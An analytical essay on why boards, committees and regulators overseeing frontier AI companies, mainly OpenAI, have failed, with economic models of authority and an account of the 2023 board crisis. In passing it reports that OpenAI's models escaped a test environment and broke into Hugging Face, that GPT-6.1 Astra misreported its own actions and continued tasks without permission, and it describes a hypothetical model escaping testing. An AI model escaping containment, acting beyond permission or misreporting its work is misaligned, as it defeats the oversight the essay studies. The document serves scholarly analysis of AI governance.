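# Why Oversight of Frontier AI Companies Has Failed: The Evidence from Their Governance Crises

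## Who oversees a frontier AI company, and what its crises are evidence for

Frontier AI companies build the most capable AI systems. Among the best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021. Leaders of both companies say that the technology could do enormous harm, and both companies have accepted unusual bodies with authority over their managers. A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI's business. At Anthropic, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company appoints a majority of the directors. These bodies are overseers, as are ordinary boards, safety committees and outside evaluators, because their job is to check a company's management.

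Between November 2023 and November 2026, the people overseeing frontier AI companies faced a series of crises. OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, and he returned within the week. Later, OpenAI's own AI agents broke into another company's servers, and OpenAI took about a week to learn that its models were responsible. The overseers did not do more to restrain the companies, perhaps because they understood too little about the technology. Or they may have understood it well enough but lacked information, the will to act, or the power to make a decision hold.

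The right remedy depends on why oversight failed. If overseers understand too little, they need expertise, which could come from AI researchers on boards, better tools for reading test results, or perhaps more capable overseers, human or artificial. If they lack information, they need a legal right to see documents and question staff. If they are unwilling to act, they need to be financially independent of the company and liable for staying silent. If they lack power, they need a veto that a court would enforce, or a regulator who holds one. The wrong remedy can leave the problem in place. A computer scientist who learns of a break-in a week late can prevent no more of it than a layman could, and full access to every log does little for a director who cannot tell which logs are alarming. The remedies can also conflict. People who know frontier models well have often worked for the companies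 that make them, or own their shares, so a board that recruits for expertise may give up some independence.

### The path of a release decision

A decision to release a new model passes through several layers of oversight. OpenAI describes its process in a safety framework, a published policy on which model capabilities call for which safeguards. The first version appeared in December 2023, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The second, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers three kinds of capability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up AI research. Each has High and Critical thresholds. A model reaches High in biology, for example, if it can give a novice with basic training meaningful help in making a known biological threat. OpenAI promises sufficient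 safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High, and already during development for one that reaches Critical. The framework covers only "severe" harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Safety staff are the first to test a model. They run automated tests with warning levels set in advance and write up the results in a Capabilities Report. A model that reaches a threshold also gets a Safeguards Report, which covers how harm could occur, which protections are meant to prevent it, how well they work and what risk remains. Everyone higher up depends on these documents, so the staff can have more influence than their rank suggests. In September 2026 OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Its researchers had found in internal testing that the model was not always honest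 about what it had done and continued tasks without asking permission, according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, which describes the decision as rare for a major developer. But safety staff work for the management they are supposed to warn, and management can reorganise them. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

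The reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold, and it can first ask for deeper tests, such as laboratory studies or trials by outside experts. It then reviews the safeguards and can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the protections too weak and propose others. Its role is only advisory. The chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints the members for one-year terms, picks the chair, and may decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no ability to "filibuster".

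The chief executive or his delegate then decides whether to go ahead and accepts whatever risk remains. The person responsible for the company's growth therefore chooses the advisers and decides whether to follow their advice.

The board and, at OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) sit above him. Under the framework, the committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), an agreement with OpenAI about its restructuring, also lets the committee halt a release that the company's own risk thresholds would permit. It is less clear whether the chief executive must wait for the committee. The agreement promises the committee an "effective approval right" over safety and security matters, but OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says only that it "may" oversee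 the company's determinations. The committee has to look at every release only if its approval is required; otherwise, a release can go ahead simply because the committee did not step in.

A trust or foundation works more slowly, because it acts mainly by choosing directors. Both OpenAI's business and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the business affects. The OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. The SSC is a committee of the Foundation's board, so the two layers overlap at OpenAI. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints four of seven directors, while the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. It is harder to find out who at Anthropic has the last word on a dangerous model.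 In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas School of Law, says he does not think he has seen an explicit rule sending such decisions to the board.

Outside assessors do much of their work earlier, while a model is still in testing, but they are not part of the chain of command. OpenAI undertakes to bring them in if it judges that a release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". For Astra, a model that came before GPT-6.1 Astra, the company said it would ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to test the model's capacity for cyberattacks before release, Help Net Security reported. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI went further and committed their companies to hosting embedded assessors, who are outside evaluators with permanent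 access of the kind employees have. This access gives them information but no veto. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluators in general as able to look and warn but not to stop anything.

Government is the layer of oversight furthest from any single release. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets, and so could negotiate conditions for OpenAI's restructuring in 2025. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) reports that Delaware's attorney general also secured conditions, including advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance. California's frontier AI statute, SB 53, requires developers to publish a safety framework and keep to it. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy this law and a European code of practice. Tyler Johnston, whose watchdog group the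 Midas Project has accused OpenAI of breaking the statute, told Fortune (2026) that the law sets a very low floor, since a company picks its own plan and has only to follow it and be honest about it. Penalties could reach millions of dollars, while OpenAI reportedly told investors in the autumn of 2026 that its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Neither the conditions on the restructuring nor the statute gives an official a vote on a particular release.

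### What an overseer needs

To stop a bad decision, an overseer at any of these layers needs four things.

- Information: the relevant facts reach the overseer in time. A landlord cannot mend a leak that the tenants never mention.
- Understanding: the overseer can judge what the facts imply. A driver sees a warning light and does not know whether it means "stop now" or "book a service".
- Will: the overseer's incentives and nerve allow action on that judgement. A passenger knows that the driver has been drinking and keeps quiet, because the driver is also his boss.
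- Power: the decision takes effect and survives resistance. A babysitter sends the children to bed, and they ring their parents, who let them stay up.

An overseer needs all four conditions at once, which makes failures hard to diagnose. One missing condition is enough to cause a failure, and several may be missing, so a reform that supplies only one may change nothing. The conditions also affect each other. A director who understands little will not know which documents to ask for, and a committee that expects the chief executive to win any fight may stop looking for reasons to challenge a decision. Economists have formally modeled the gap between having the right to decide and actually controlling the decision.

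Rosenbacke and colleagues draw up a similar list. They say that institutional control requires identifiable people with information, authority, independence and time. Authority corresponds to power here, and independence to a large part of will. Time belongs with information, because facts that arrive after the release are of little use. Their list has no separate entry for understanding. They do worry that AI systems may advance beyond anyone's ability to explain them, but the remedies they put first are named decision-makers, a supervisor who can stop a project, and published figures on how long building and checking take. This suggests that they don't see ignorance as the main problem.

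"Understanding" covers two skills, technical knowledge of AI and skill in governance. OpenAI treats any single test of a frontier model's capabilities as a lower bound, since users may later find better ways to draw a capability out. A director who does not know this will read "below the threshold" as "safe", when it means that the testers have not yet seen the model do the dangerous thing. Governance skill means knowing how to run a board, including what to put in writing, when to call a lawyer, whom to tell before a vote, and how to phrase a demand so that management cannot half-comply. A professor of machine learning may have little governance skill, and a retired bank chairman may know little about AI. The directors who dismissed OpenAI's chief executive in 2023 may have known enough about neural networks but lacked governance skill, power, or both. If the gap is in governance skill,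 adding AI researchers to the board will not close it.

### The episodes in order

- November 2023: OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive, Sam Altman. He returns four days later, and most of the directors who removed him leave, as Stokel-Walker recounts.
- December 2023: OpenAI publishes its first Preparedness Framework.
- May 2024: OpenAI announces the SSC, by the date that OpenAI (2025) gave in an update for the Paris AI summit.
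- September 2024: OpenAI makes the SSC an independent oversight committee of the board, with Zico Kolter, who heads Carnegie Mellon's machine learning department, in the chair.
- October 2025: OpenAI turns its business into a public benefit corporation under the Foundation's control, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware attach conditions.
- February 2026: The Midas Project accuses OpenAI of breaking California's law with the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model.
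- May 2026: A jury rejects Elon Musk's suit over OpenAI's shift away from its nonprofit origins, as reported by Tabios (2026), in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*.
- July 2026: OpenAI discloses that its models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.
- August 2026: OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and pauses work on the model that does not meet stricter security rules.
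- September 2026: Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for a slower pace and Altman agrees. OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar", in the words that its head of safety systems used in a statement reported in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.
- November 2026: Anthropic lists on the Nasdaq on the 19th. The offering and related private placements bring in more than $107 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

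Nearly every line is about OpenAI. That may mean its oversight is worse than other companies', or only that OpenAI has had a boardroom fight reported in the newspapers, a public trial and document requests from two attorneys general, while Anthropic had none of these and filed no prospectus until 2026.

### What the public record leaves out

Crises are easier to see than quiet successes. Suppose a committee questions fifty releases and gets its way in forty-five with a phone call. The other five reach the newspapers, so anyone who judges the committee only by news stories would conclude that it always fails.

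Something of this kind has probably happened with the SSC. Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, that its requests for more data had held up releases on many other occasions, and that it had met no pushback. The testimony appears in a report by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that regards the restructuring as a major loss for the public and so has little reason to flatter the committee. If Kolter is right, oversight at OpenAI has worked more often than the chronology suggests. But he was describing his own committee, and we don't know when or why it acted. His account also became public more or less by accident, because the case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026) reports that the judge warned the lawyers against getting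 "sidetracked" by the dangers of AI.

Failures can also stay hidden. If a committee approves a risky model and nothing goes wrong, no incident reveals the mistake, so there may be more failures than visible crises. Companies also have reasons to publicise their own restraint. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra was real and presumably expensive, but the company presented it as its own choice, which leaves open whether any overseer had pressed for it.

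The other limit is that most of the internal record is unpublished. "They're not required to make very much public," Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker. Not For Private Gain lists what OpenAI has not published: the board resolution that sets out the SSC's authority, the contract language that would show which decisions count as "safety and security", and any account of whether the committee knew of earlier escapes from test environments before the Hugging Face break-in. The contract must go to California's attorney general, but the public has not seen it. Outsiders who study these companies are in much the same position as a badly informed director, because management knows things they do not and can choose what to pass on. This is known as information asymmetry.

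These gaps affect the four conditions unevenly. A lack of information often shows up afterwards in a timeline, for example when staff noticed something in May but the board did not hear of it until July. A lack of power tends to end in an open fight, with resignations and letters. A lack of will and poor understanding leave fewer traces, because the minutes may look the same whether a director misread a report or preferred not to press the point. The public record therefore probably makes failures of information and power look more common than they are, and failures of understanding look rarer. Only testimony, or documents that show what an overseer thought at the time, can do much to correct this.

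## How to tell a lack of understanding from a lack of information, will or power

An owner can have the right to overrule her manager and still have little control over what he does. Economists have studied this problem for decades, and their models help to separate the four conditions by showing how an overseer who is neither ignorant nor timid can end up approving almost everything.

### Why a capable overseer approves what she has not checked

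Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) distinguishes formal authority, the legal right to decide, from real authority, actual control over the decision. In their model, a principal, such as a board of directors, hires an agent, such as management, to find a project and carry it out. At first the projects all look alike, and some would be very bad, so neither party would pick one blindly. Doing nothing pays zero. The principal earns a profit B from her favourite project, and the agent gets a private benefit b, such as perks or better career prospects, from his. Their interests partly overlap, so if the agent's favourite goes ahead, the principal can expect αB, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well his choice suits her.

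Both of them investigate. The principal learns the facts about every project with probability E, and the agent learns them with probability e. The principal holds formal authority, so there are three possible outcomes:

- With probability E, the principal knows the facts and picks her own favourite.
- With probability (1−E)e, only the agent knows them. He proposes his favourite and she approves it.
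- With probability (1−E)(1−e), neither knows anything and nothing happens.

Suppose E is 0.2 and e is 0.9. The principal then makes a real choice 20% of the time, the agent in effect decides 72% of the time, and nothing happens in the remaining 8%. The agent has no legal right to decide anything, but the principal approves his proposals, which is sensible given how little she knows. They are worth something to her on average, and if she substituted a project she knew nothing about, she might do much worse.

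An overseer could know more, but learning takes effort. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal keeps investigating until the burden of a little more effort equals the gain from it. That gain is (1−αe)B, which is how much better off she is if she knows the facts herself than if she leaves the matter to the agent. With e at 0.9, the gain is 0.19B if the agent's choices suit her well (α = 0.9) and 0.73B, almost four times as much, if they suit her badly (α = 0.3). An overseer who trusts management therefore has little reason to study what it is doing. The model assumes that the principal knows how far her interests and the agent's agree. A real director may overestimate this, and then she will check too little and have no way of noticing.

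Aghion and Tirole also identify circumstances that shift control to the agent without changing the legal position. A principal who supervises many agents learns less about each. If the decision is urgent, she makes only a cursory check, or none. If several principals share the benefit of checking, each may leave it to the others. They remark that directors who get involved only once the documents arrive usually have to rubber-stamp the annual report. All of this could apply to a part-time safety committee that receives a long technical report a few days before a launch.

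The basic model fits AI safety badly in one respect. It assumes that the agent's preferred choice may be worth nothing to the principal but can't hurt her, whereas a dangerous release could. Suppose the agent's choice earns her a profit B with probability α and otherwise causes a loss L. She should then approve it blindly only if αB is greater than (1−α)L. If α is 0.9, she should refuse blind approval whenever the possible loss is more than nine times the possible profit. Harm on the scale that OpenAI's framework calls severe would easily meet that condition.

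Aghion and Tirole discuss a similar case in a footnote. A principal who knows that one of the projects would harm her can, without investigating herself, refuse to approve anything until the agent shows her evidence that the proposed project is not the harmful one. A safety framework rests on the same idea, since the company promises not to release a model until staff have produced the reports. But this works only if nothing happens without the principal's approval and she can verify the evidence. A test that establishes only a lower bound on what a model can do does not rule out the harmful project.

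Oversight also depends on whether the overseer must approve a decision beforehand or can only stop it afterwards. Aghion and Tirole consider an agent who needs no prior approval but whom the principal can stop afterwards at some loss to herself. She then intervenes only if the harm she would prevent is greater than that loss. The published documents leave open whether OpenAI's chief executive must wait for the Safety and Security Committee. If he need not, the committee will let more releases pass than it would if he had to wait, even with the same members and the same facts.

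The model does not separate information from understanding, because "learning the facts" covers both receiving a document and grasping what it implies, and a single number represents both. It also leaves out failures caused by a lack of power, because an informed principal in the model always gets her way.

### What management chooses to pass on

So far the principal has found things out for herself, but an overseer learns most of what she knows from the people she oversees. In an extension of the model, the agent can give the principal information that makes her own investigation easier. Let β be the share of his private benefit that he can expect if she takes over the decision and chooses her favourite option. He helps her if β is greater than e, the probability that he knows the facts. If he knows the facts nine times out of ten but would keep only half his benefit under her choice, he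 does better by staying quiet.

In *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, Adams and Ferreira (2007) apply this kind of reasoning to chief executives. A board both advises and monitors the chief executive. If he tells the directors what he knows, they can advise him better, but they can also monitor him more closely. He may therefore tell independent directors less, because they are tougher monitors. Adams and Ferreira conclude that shareholders can be better off with a board that is friendly to management, because the chief executive will tell it more.

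What is best for shareholders need not be best for the public. A friendly board gets more information but has less will to act on it. An ordinary board can offer a chief executive advice in return for candour, but a committee whose only job is safety and whose only power is to delay a product has little to offer him, so he has little reason to tell it more than the rules require. Such a committee therefore needs a legal right of access to documents and staff more than an ordinary board does. A director's expertise could make a chief executive more or less willing to confide in her, because she gives better advice but is harder to fool.

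AI itself may make chief executives less candid with their boards. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2026) models a chief executive who faces a problem of unknown difficulty and has an even chance of solving it alone. She can ask the board for help, but asking suggests that she is less able and makes the board more likely to replace her. An AI adviser is private and almost free. If it could solve 60% of the problems she can't (an invented figure), she would have reason to bring the board only 20 problems in every 100, rather than 50. Shareholders respond by choosing a less independent board, so that she will be more willing to consult it. Directors can use AI too, but this undoes the effect only if AI improves their skills more than hers. That seems unlikely at a frontier AI company, where management gets the newest models first.

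An INSEAD working paper, *AI and Corporate Governance*, is more hopeful, arguing that AI could narrow the gap between what managers and boards know and let directors follow the company between meetings. That may well be true of information already in files the board can open. But Ferreira and Li's point is about what the chief executive puts in those files, and using AI to read them better does not help with that. Their model is theoretical, though, and does not estimate the size of the effect.

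### When the decision does not hold

Neither line of theory deals with directors who know the facts, decide, and then see the decision overturned. Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, raised this concern shortly after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive and then lost to him. His article *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023) drew five lessons and a warning from the episode.

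Most of the lessons concern power and will. Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023) summarizes Tallarita's argument that a company serious about a social purpose has to limit the power of both investors and executives. Even then, the profit motive tends to prevail, which the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call "amoral drift". Independent directors are not enough, because having no stake in profit does not give a director a reason to pursue safety. Directors also need incentives to pursue it, or outside scrutiny of what the board does. Tallarita sees the best hope in making safety profitable.

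OpenAI's investors had no formal say over the company, but the board lost the fight because Microsoft could offer jobs to Altman and his colleagues. Matteo Gatti, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, explains that this came close to buying OpenAI without paying its shareholders. A charter binds a company, but its people can leave and take their knowledge with them. If a company bound itself completely, investors would prefer a rival that was vaguer about profit. This argument implies that one company's legal documents cannot supply the power to oversee it, however well they are drafted.

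Only one lesson concerns understanding, and it weakens the case for putting more AI researchers on boards. Tallarita thinks directors need "cognitive distance", a view of the risks that differs from the developers' own. Board Agenda reports his suggestion that the board that dismissed Altman may have had too little of it because it included many AI experts, and that the business people who replaced them may also have too little. If he is right, technical knowledge is only part of understanding, because a director can fully understand a test report and still share the blind spots of the people who wrote it.

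He warns that even a board with full legal power may be unable to switch off a system that has become uncontrollable, and concludes that governments must regulate such risks as they regulate nuclear proliferation. The lessons rest heavily on one week at one company, and the warning depends on how AI develops. The point about talent is stronger because it holds wherever a few employees are hard to replace and free to leave.

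### The four conditions as a product

An overseer stops a bad decision only if all four conditions hold. The chance of that is the product of four probabilities:

Chance of success = P(information) × P(understanding, given information) × P(will, given both) × P(power, given all three)

Each probability is the chance of meeting one condition given that the earlier ones have been met. For example, the second is the chance that an overseer understands the facts once she has them, and the fourth is the chance that her decision takes effect once she has made it.

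In an example with invented numbers, information arrives in time in 50% of cases. The overseer understands it in 80% of those, is willing to act in 60% of the cases it understands, and prevails in 30% of the cases where it acts. The chance of success is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.072, or about 7%. Perfect understanding would raise it to 9%, perfect will to 12%, perfect information to 14.4%, and perfect power to 24%. Doubling power from 30% to 60% would raise it as much as perfect information would.

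Improving understanding adds so little because it was already high. If understanding were 0.3 and power 0.8, the chance of success would still be 0.072, but adding expertise would help most. Nobody has measured these probabilities for any AI company. The formula shows which quantities we need evidence about, but not which condition is missing.

It also shows why counting failures can mislead. Of a thousand bad decisions under the original numbers, the overseer never learns the facts about 500. She misunderstands 100 of the rest, lets 160 pass for lack of will, lacks the power to stop 168, and stops the remaining 72. With perfect power she would stop 240, but with perfect information only 144, even though lack of information accounts for half of all cases, because most of the cases that better information rescued would fail at a later stage. Incident reports usually name the first thing that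 went wrong, which may not be the thing most worth fixing.

Improvements also reinforce each other. Perfect understanding adds 0.018 to the chance of success at the original level of power, and 0.036 once power has doubled. So even if lack of power explains most failures so far, expertise may help more as overseers gain power.

The formula counts only bad decisions, so it ignores the harm an overseer can do by blocking a good one, or by removing a chief executive and making matters worse. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) argues that Altman's dismissal nearly wiped out the investors and may have left OpenAI less safe, since some of its most safety-minded researchers later left to start competitors. Ben & Jerry's risk is named after the ice-cream maker that Unilever bought in 2000. Unilever agreed to an independent board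 to guard the company's social mission, but the arrangement eventually broke down. Governance Intelligence's summary of the argument describes the danger as overreach by directors who answer to nobody.

The best reason not to treat power as the whole answer is that poor understanding does more damage when the overseer is more powerful. Suppose an overseer misreads one harmless release in ten as dangerous. If her decisions take effect 30% of the time, most of those mistakes do no harm. If her power doubles, so that her decisions take effect 60% of the time, twice as many of the mistakes do damage.

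### What each failure leaves in the record

The same bad outcome can result from an overseer's lack of understanding, information, will or power. In a hypothetical case, testers find that a new model breaks out of its test environment in three runs out of fifty, the company releases the model, and harm follows. To tell the causes apart, one can ask what the documents would show under each, and whether a more expert overseer in the same position would have acted differently.

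- Information: the facts never reached her. The report stayed with the testing team, or the committee got it a week after the launch. A more expert overseer would not have acted differently, because she would have had nothing to act on. The exception is an expert who would have known that such a test must exist and asked for it.
- Understanding: she received the warning and misread it. The committee had the report in time, took three in fifty for a low failure rate, and did not ask how often customers would run the model. Here a more expert overseer would have acted differently. At a million runs, the same rate means 60,000 escapes.
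- Will: she acknowledged the risk and accepted it. The minutes call the finding serious and approve the release because a rival is about to launch. A more expert overseer with the same loyalties and the same shares would have felt more uneasy and voted the same way. One with less to lose might not have.
- Power: she made a decision and others reversed or ignored it. The committee voted for a delay and the company went ahead, or the board gave in when staff threatened to leave. More technical expertise would have changed nothing. More governance skill might have, if a better-prepared board could have lined up support before the vote.

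The imagined expert has to be "in the same seat", with the same papers on the same day and the same pay, colleagues and legal powers. The expert also must not know how events turned out. People who say that a board needed more experts often picture someone who is also independent, full-time and brave, and then credit expertise with what those other qualities would have achieved. Real cases almost never allow a fair comparison, but experiments can give two people the same documents and vary only what they know.

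Some of the signs are ambiguous. An overseer has to weigh risks against benefits, and one who accepts a risk may simply have judged the benefits greater. Accepting it is evidence of weak will if she acted against her own stated judgement, or if her mandate was safety but her reasons concerned rivals and revenue. Silence can also be deliberate. Aghion and Tirole describe superiors who build a reputation for intervening only in important matters. They distinguish this from rubber-stamping, but the two would look much alike in the minutes.

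They also propose finding out who really has authority by asking people, looking at who benefited from past decisions and whom others in the organisation court, and counting how often superiors overrule subordinates. The count of overrulings needs correcting, because subordinates who expect a refusal don't make the proposal. This makes it hard to interpret Zico Kolter's testimony that the SSC had twice formally asked OpenAI for a delay. Two requests could mean that the committee rarely stands up to management, or that management rarely brings it anything it would reject. Telling which is true would require seeing the proposals that staff dropped before they reached the committee.

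### Why the causes tangle

The formula treats the four conditions as separate steps. In practice a change in one often changes the others.

Expertise helps an overseer notice what is missing. A specialist who gets a report with no section on cyberattacks notices the omission and asks about it, while a layman thinks the report is complete. Using the invented numbers again, suppose that an expert director raises understanding from 0.8 to 1 and, by asking better questions, raises information from 0.5 to 0.6. The chance of success rises from 0.072 to 0.108, twice the gain from better understanding alone. But if she also owns shares in the company or hopes to work there again, and this lowers will from 0.6 to 0.4, the chance of success returns to 0.6 × 1 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.072. In a before-and-after comparison, expertise would seem to make no difference, because her incentives cancelled the large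 gain it brought.

Incentives also affect how much people learn. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal investigates more when she has more to gain. If a director skips the technical appendix because she expects to be overruled, and later misreads a warning, her lack of power caused her ignorance. Tallarita objects to relying on financial independence alone because it removes a reason to ignore problems but doesn't provide a reason to look for them. A trustee who earns nothing from the company's success may still work hard out of conscience or concern for her reputation, though the model includes neither motive.

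Management can make its reports needlessly hard to follow. It can bury one alarming result in four hundred pages, rename the tests from one report to the next, or define a threshold so that only its own staff can apply it. Aghion and Tirole's agent does something milder when he withholds information that would make the principal's inquiry easier, because he expects to lose if she is informed. An overseer who gives up on a needlessly difficult report seems to lack expertise. A more expert one might have got through it, so even the counterfactual test would suggest a lack of understanding. But limiting the report to ten pages might be a simpler remedy than finding a more expert overseer.

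After a disaster, "we did not understand" is a convenient excuse because it sounds less shameful in the press than "we knew and went ahead". It is less useful in court than one might expect. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes, with reference to Australian, British and Delaware law, that directors must take reasonable steps to inform themselves and to keep systems that bring material risks to the board. On the paper's reading, a director ought to know even about AI agents that staff use without permission.

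Plaintiffs have a motive to say that a defendant knew about a problem, whereas defendants benefit from pleading ignorance. Blycha and colleagues report that in a suit filed on 16 November 2026, the State of California alleges that OpenAI "knowingly" developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. In other words, the state alleges that OpenAI lacked will or power. Because of these motives, what people say after the event about their own or others' knowledge is weak evidence. Emails and minutes from before the event are better evidence, because the people who wrote them didn't yet know what they would later need to claim.

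Statistical studies of boards have a related problem. Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach explain in a survey of the research that the same circumstances can shape both who sits on a board and how it behaves. For example, a powerful chief executive might pick prominent AI researchers he gets on with. A study of many such companies might find that boards with experts intervene less and conclude that experts are poor monitors, when the chief executive's power had determined both who joined the board and how little it did.

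### What surveyed experts believe

A recent survey of AI risk specialists gives some support to incentives as the explanation. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 specialists from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round, participants saw each other's anonymous ratings and reasons and could revise their own. They rated 24 risks, including governance failure and competitive dynamics (a race that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems). They put the chance of these two risks causing a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, at 14 to 17% if organisations carried on as before. With practical and affordable countermeasures, the estimate for competitive dynamics fell to 7%.

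Experts commented that the pressure to race and the advantage of moving first make the worst risks possible. Saeri and colleagues conclude that the companies best placed to prevent harm bear the burden of caution while the public gets most of the benefit, which gives those companies a reason to be less cautious. In the terms used here, this problem is mainly a lack of will.

These are opinions, and they bear on company oversight only indirectly. The specialists had no track record as forecasters, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do. The seven types of actor they rated did not include company boards; the closest was the developer as a whole. The survey also had no question about whether those in charge fail because they understand too little or because they have reasons not to act. It combined an actor's ability to address a risk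 and its obligation to do so into a single rating of responsibility, so a high score for developers doesn't show whether the specialists thought developers lacked the skill or the motive.

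## Testimony and records: the OpenAI board in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, four directors of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Dismissing him was the strongest power they had, but the following Tuesday the board agreed to take him back. Several of the people involved have since described the episode under oath.

### How far to trust the records

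The best evidence comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's turn away from its nonprofit origins, which went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. The jury heard from three of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman: Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever, who was also OpenAI's chief scientist. It also heard from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and from Altman.

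Sworn testimony can still be unreliable because witnesses misremember events and lawyers choose what to present. The witnesses were describing events more than two years old. Musk's side wanted to discredit Altman, and Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyers cited Murati, Sutskever and Toner against Altman in cross-examination. Jurors saw only segments of McCauley's recorded deposition, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

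Some witnesses had interests of their own. Sutskever said in his deposition that he still had a stake in OpenAI, that it had grown in value since he left, and that the company was probably paying his lawyers. His criticism of Altman therefore went against his financial interest, though he also had his own decision to justify. Shivon Zilis, who left the board earlier in 2023, has a close and complicated relationship with Musk, according to Local News Matters (2026). The Verge's live coverage reported that Musk's lawyers also represented her (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026), so her evidence is most useful where it matches another person's.

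OpenAI's summary of an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale ranks just below the testimony as evidence. The firm's lawyers saw far more than the jury did, but the public has only the few paragraphs that OpenAI chose to publish. Statements from the week of the crisis are short and guarded. Interviews, magazine articles and books from later years contain the most detail, but nobody cross-examined the people behind them. For example, according to one newspaper account, Sutskever expected the staff to cheer when Altman was fired, but he testified that he had expected them not to feel strongly either way.

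### Who sat on the board

The board had six members. Altman ran the business with Greg Brockman, who was both the company's president and the board's chair. Sutskever, a co-founder and one of the world's best-known machine-learning researchers, led its science. The other three did not work for OpenAI. Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora. Toner worked on AI policy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The Mendocino Voice reports that McCauley, a technology entrepreneur and AI educator, had joined the board in November 2018.

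Few corporate boards know as much about their company's technology as this one did, since Sutskever, one of the four directors who acted, was in charge of the research. But the outside directors saw less of the company from day to day. Sutskever testified that he had not dealt with Toner or McCauley often before that autumn, and that McCauley was on the premises about as often as the board met. He said they seemed to have some familiarity with OpenAI's operations, but he found it hard to judge.

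Sutskever said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year but had not thought it feasible while most directors were obviously friendly to Altman. It became feasible after several directors left in quick succession. With six members remaining, four votes were enough to dismiss him, and losing any one of the four would have produced a tie.

In October, Toner published a co-written paper arguing that the release of ChatGPT had pushed rivals to rush out their own products. Altman complained that the paper had harmed OpenAI and sought support for removing her from the board, according to Inc.'s *OpenAI Ex-Board Member Speaks–Barely–About Altman Firing*. McCauley testified about this campaign. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* recounts that Altman falsely told another director that McCauley wanted Toner out. Sutskever thought the paper was close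 to inappropriate for a director to publish, and said he had at some point expressed support for removing her.

Willison (2023) preserved a comment from that week by Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, who argued that Toner's removal would have given Altman a temporary majority, which he could have made permanent by appointing friendly directors. If Sutskever was on Altman's side, the two of them and Brockman would have held three of the five remaining votes. Sutskever was by then collecting evidence against Altman, but Toner and McCauley could still reasonably have feared losing control of the board if they delayed.

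### What the outside directors did not know

McCauley testified that OpenAI's structure could work only if management kept the board informed. The former directors complained that management had failed to do this regarding the launch of ChatGPT, Altman's financial interests and the company's safety reviews.

The strongest evidence concerns the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Toner testified that she learned of it from screenshots on Twitter. She said she was not surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed and had concluded that Altman did not want to help it oversee him. Daily Journal reported her testimony as one example of a wider pattern of secrecy that she alleged. Zilis, a director at the time of the launch, testified that the whole board had voiced extreme concern. But Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were also directors and almost certainly knew about the launch,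 so the information gap was between the directors who worked at OpenAI and those who did not.

On conflicts of interest, Toner said in a 2024 podcast interview that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund, while he presented himself as a director with no financial stake. Zilis was worried that OpenAI was considering a deal with Helion, a nuclear energy company without a finished product, in which both Altman and Brockman had invested. She knew about that conflict, so her example concerns Altman's judgement more than his openness.

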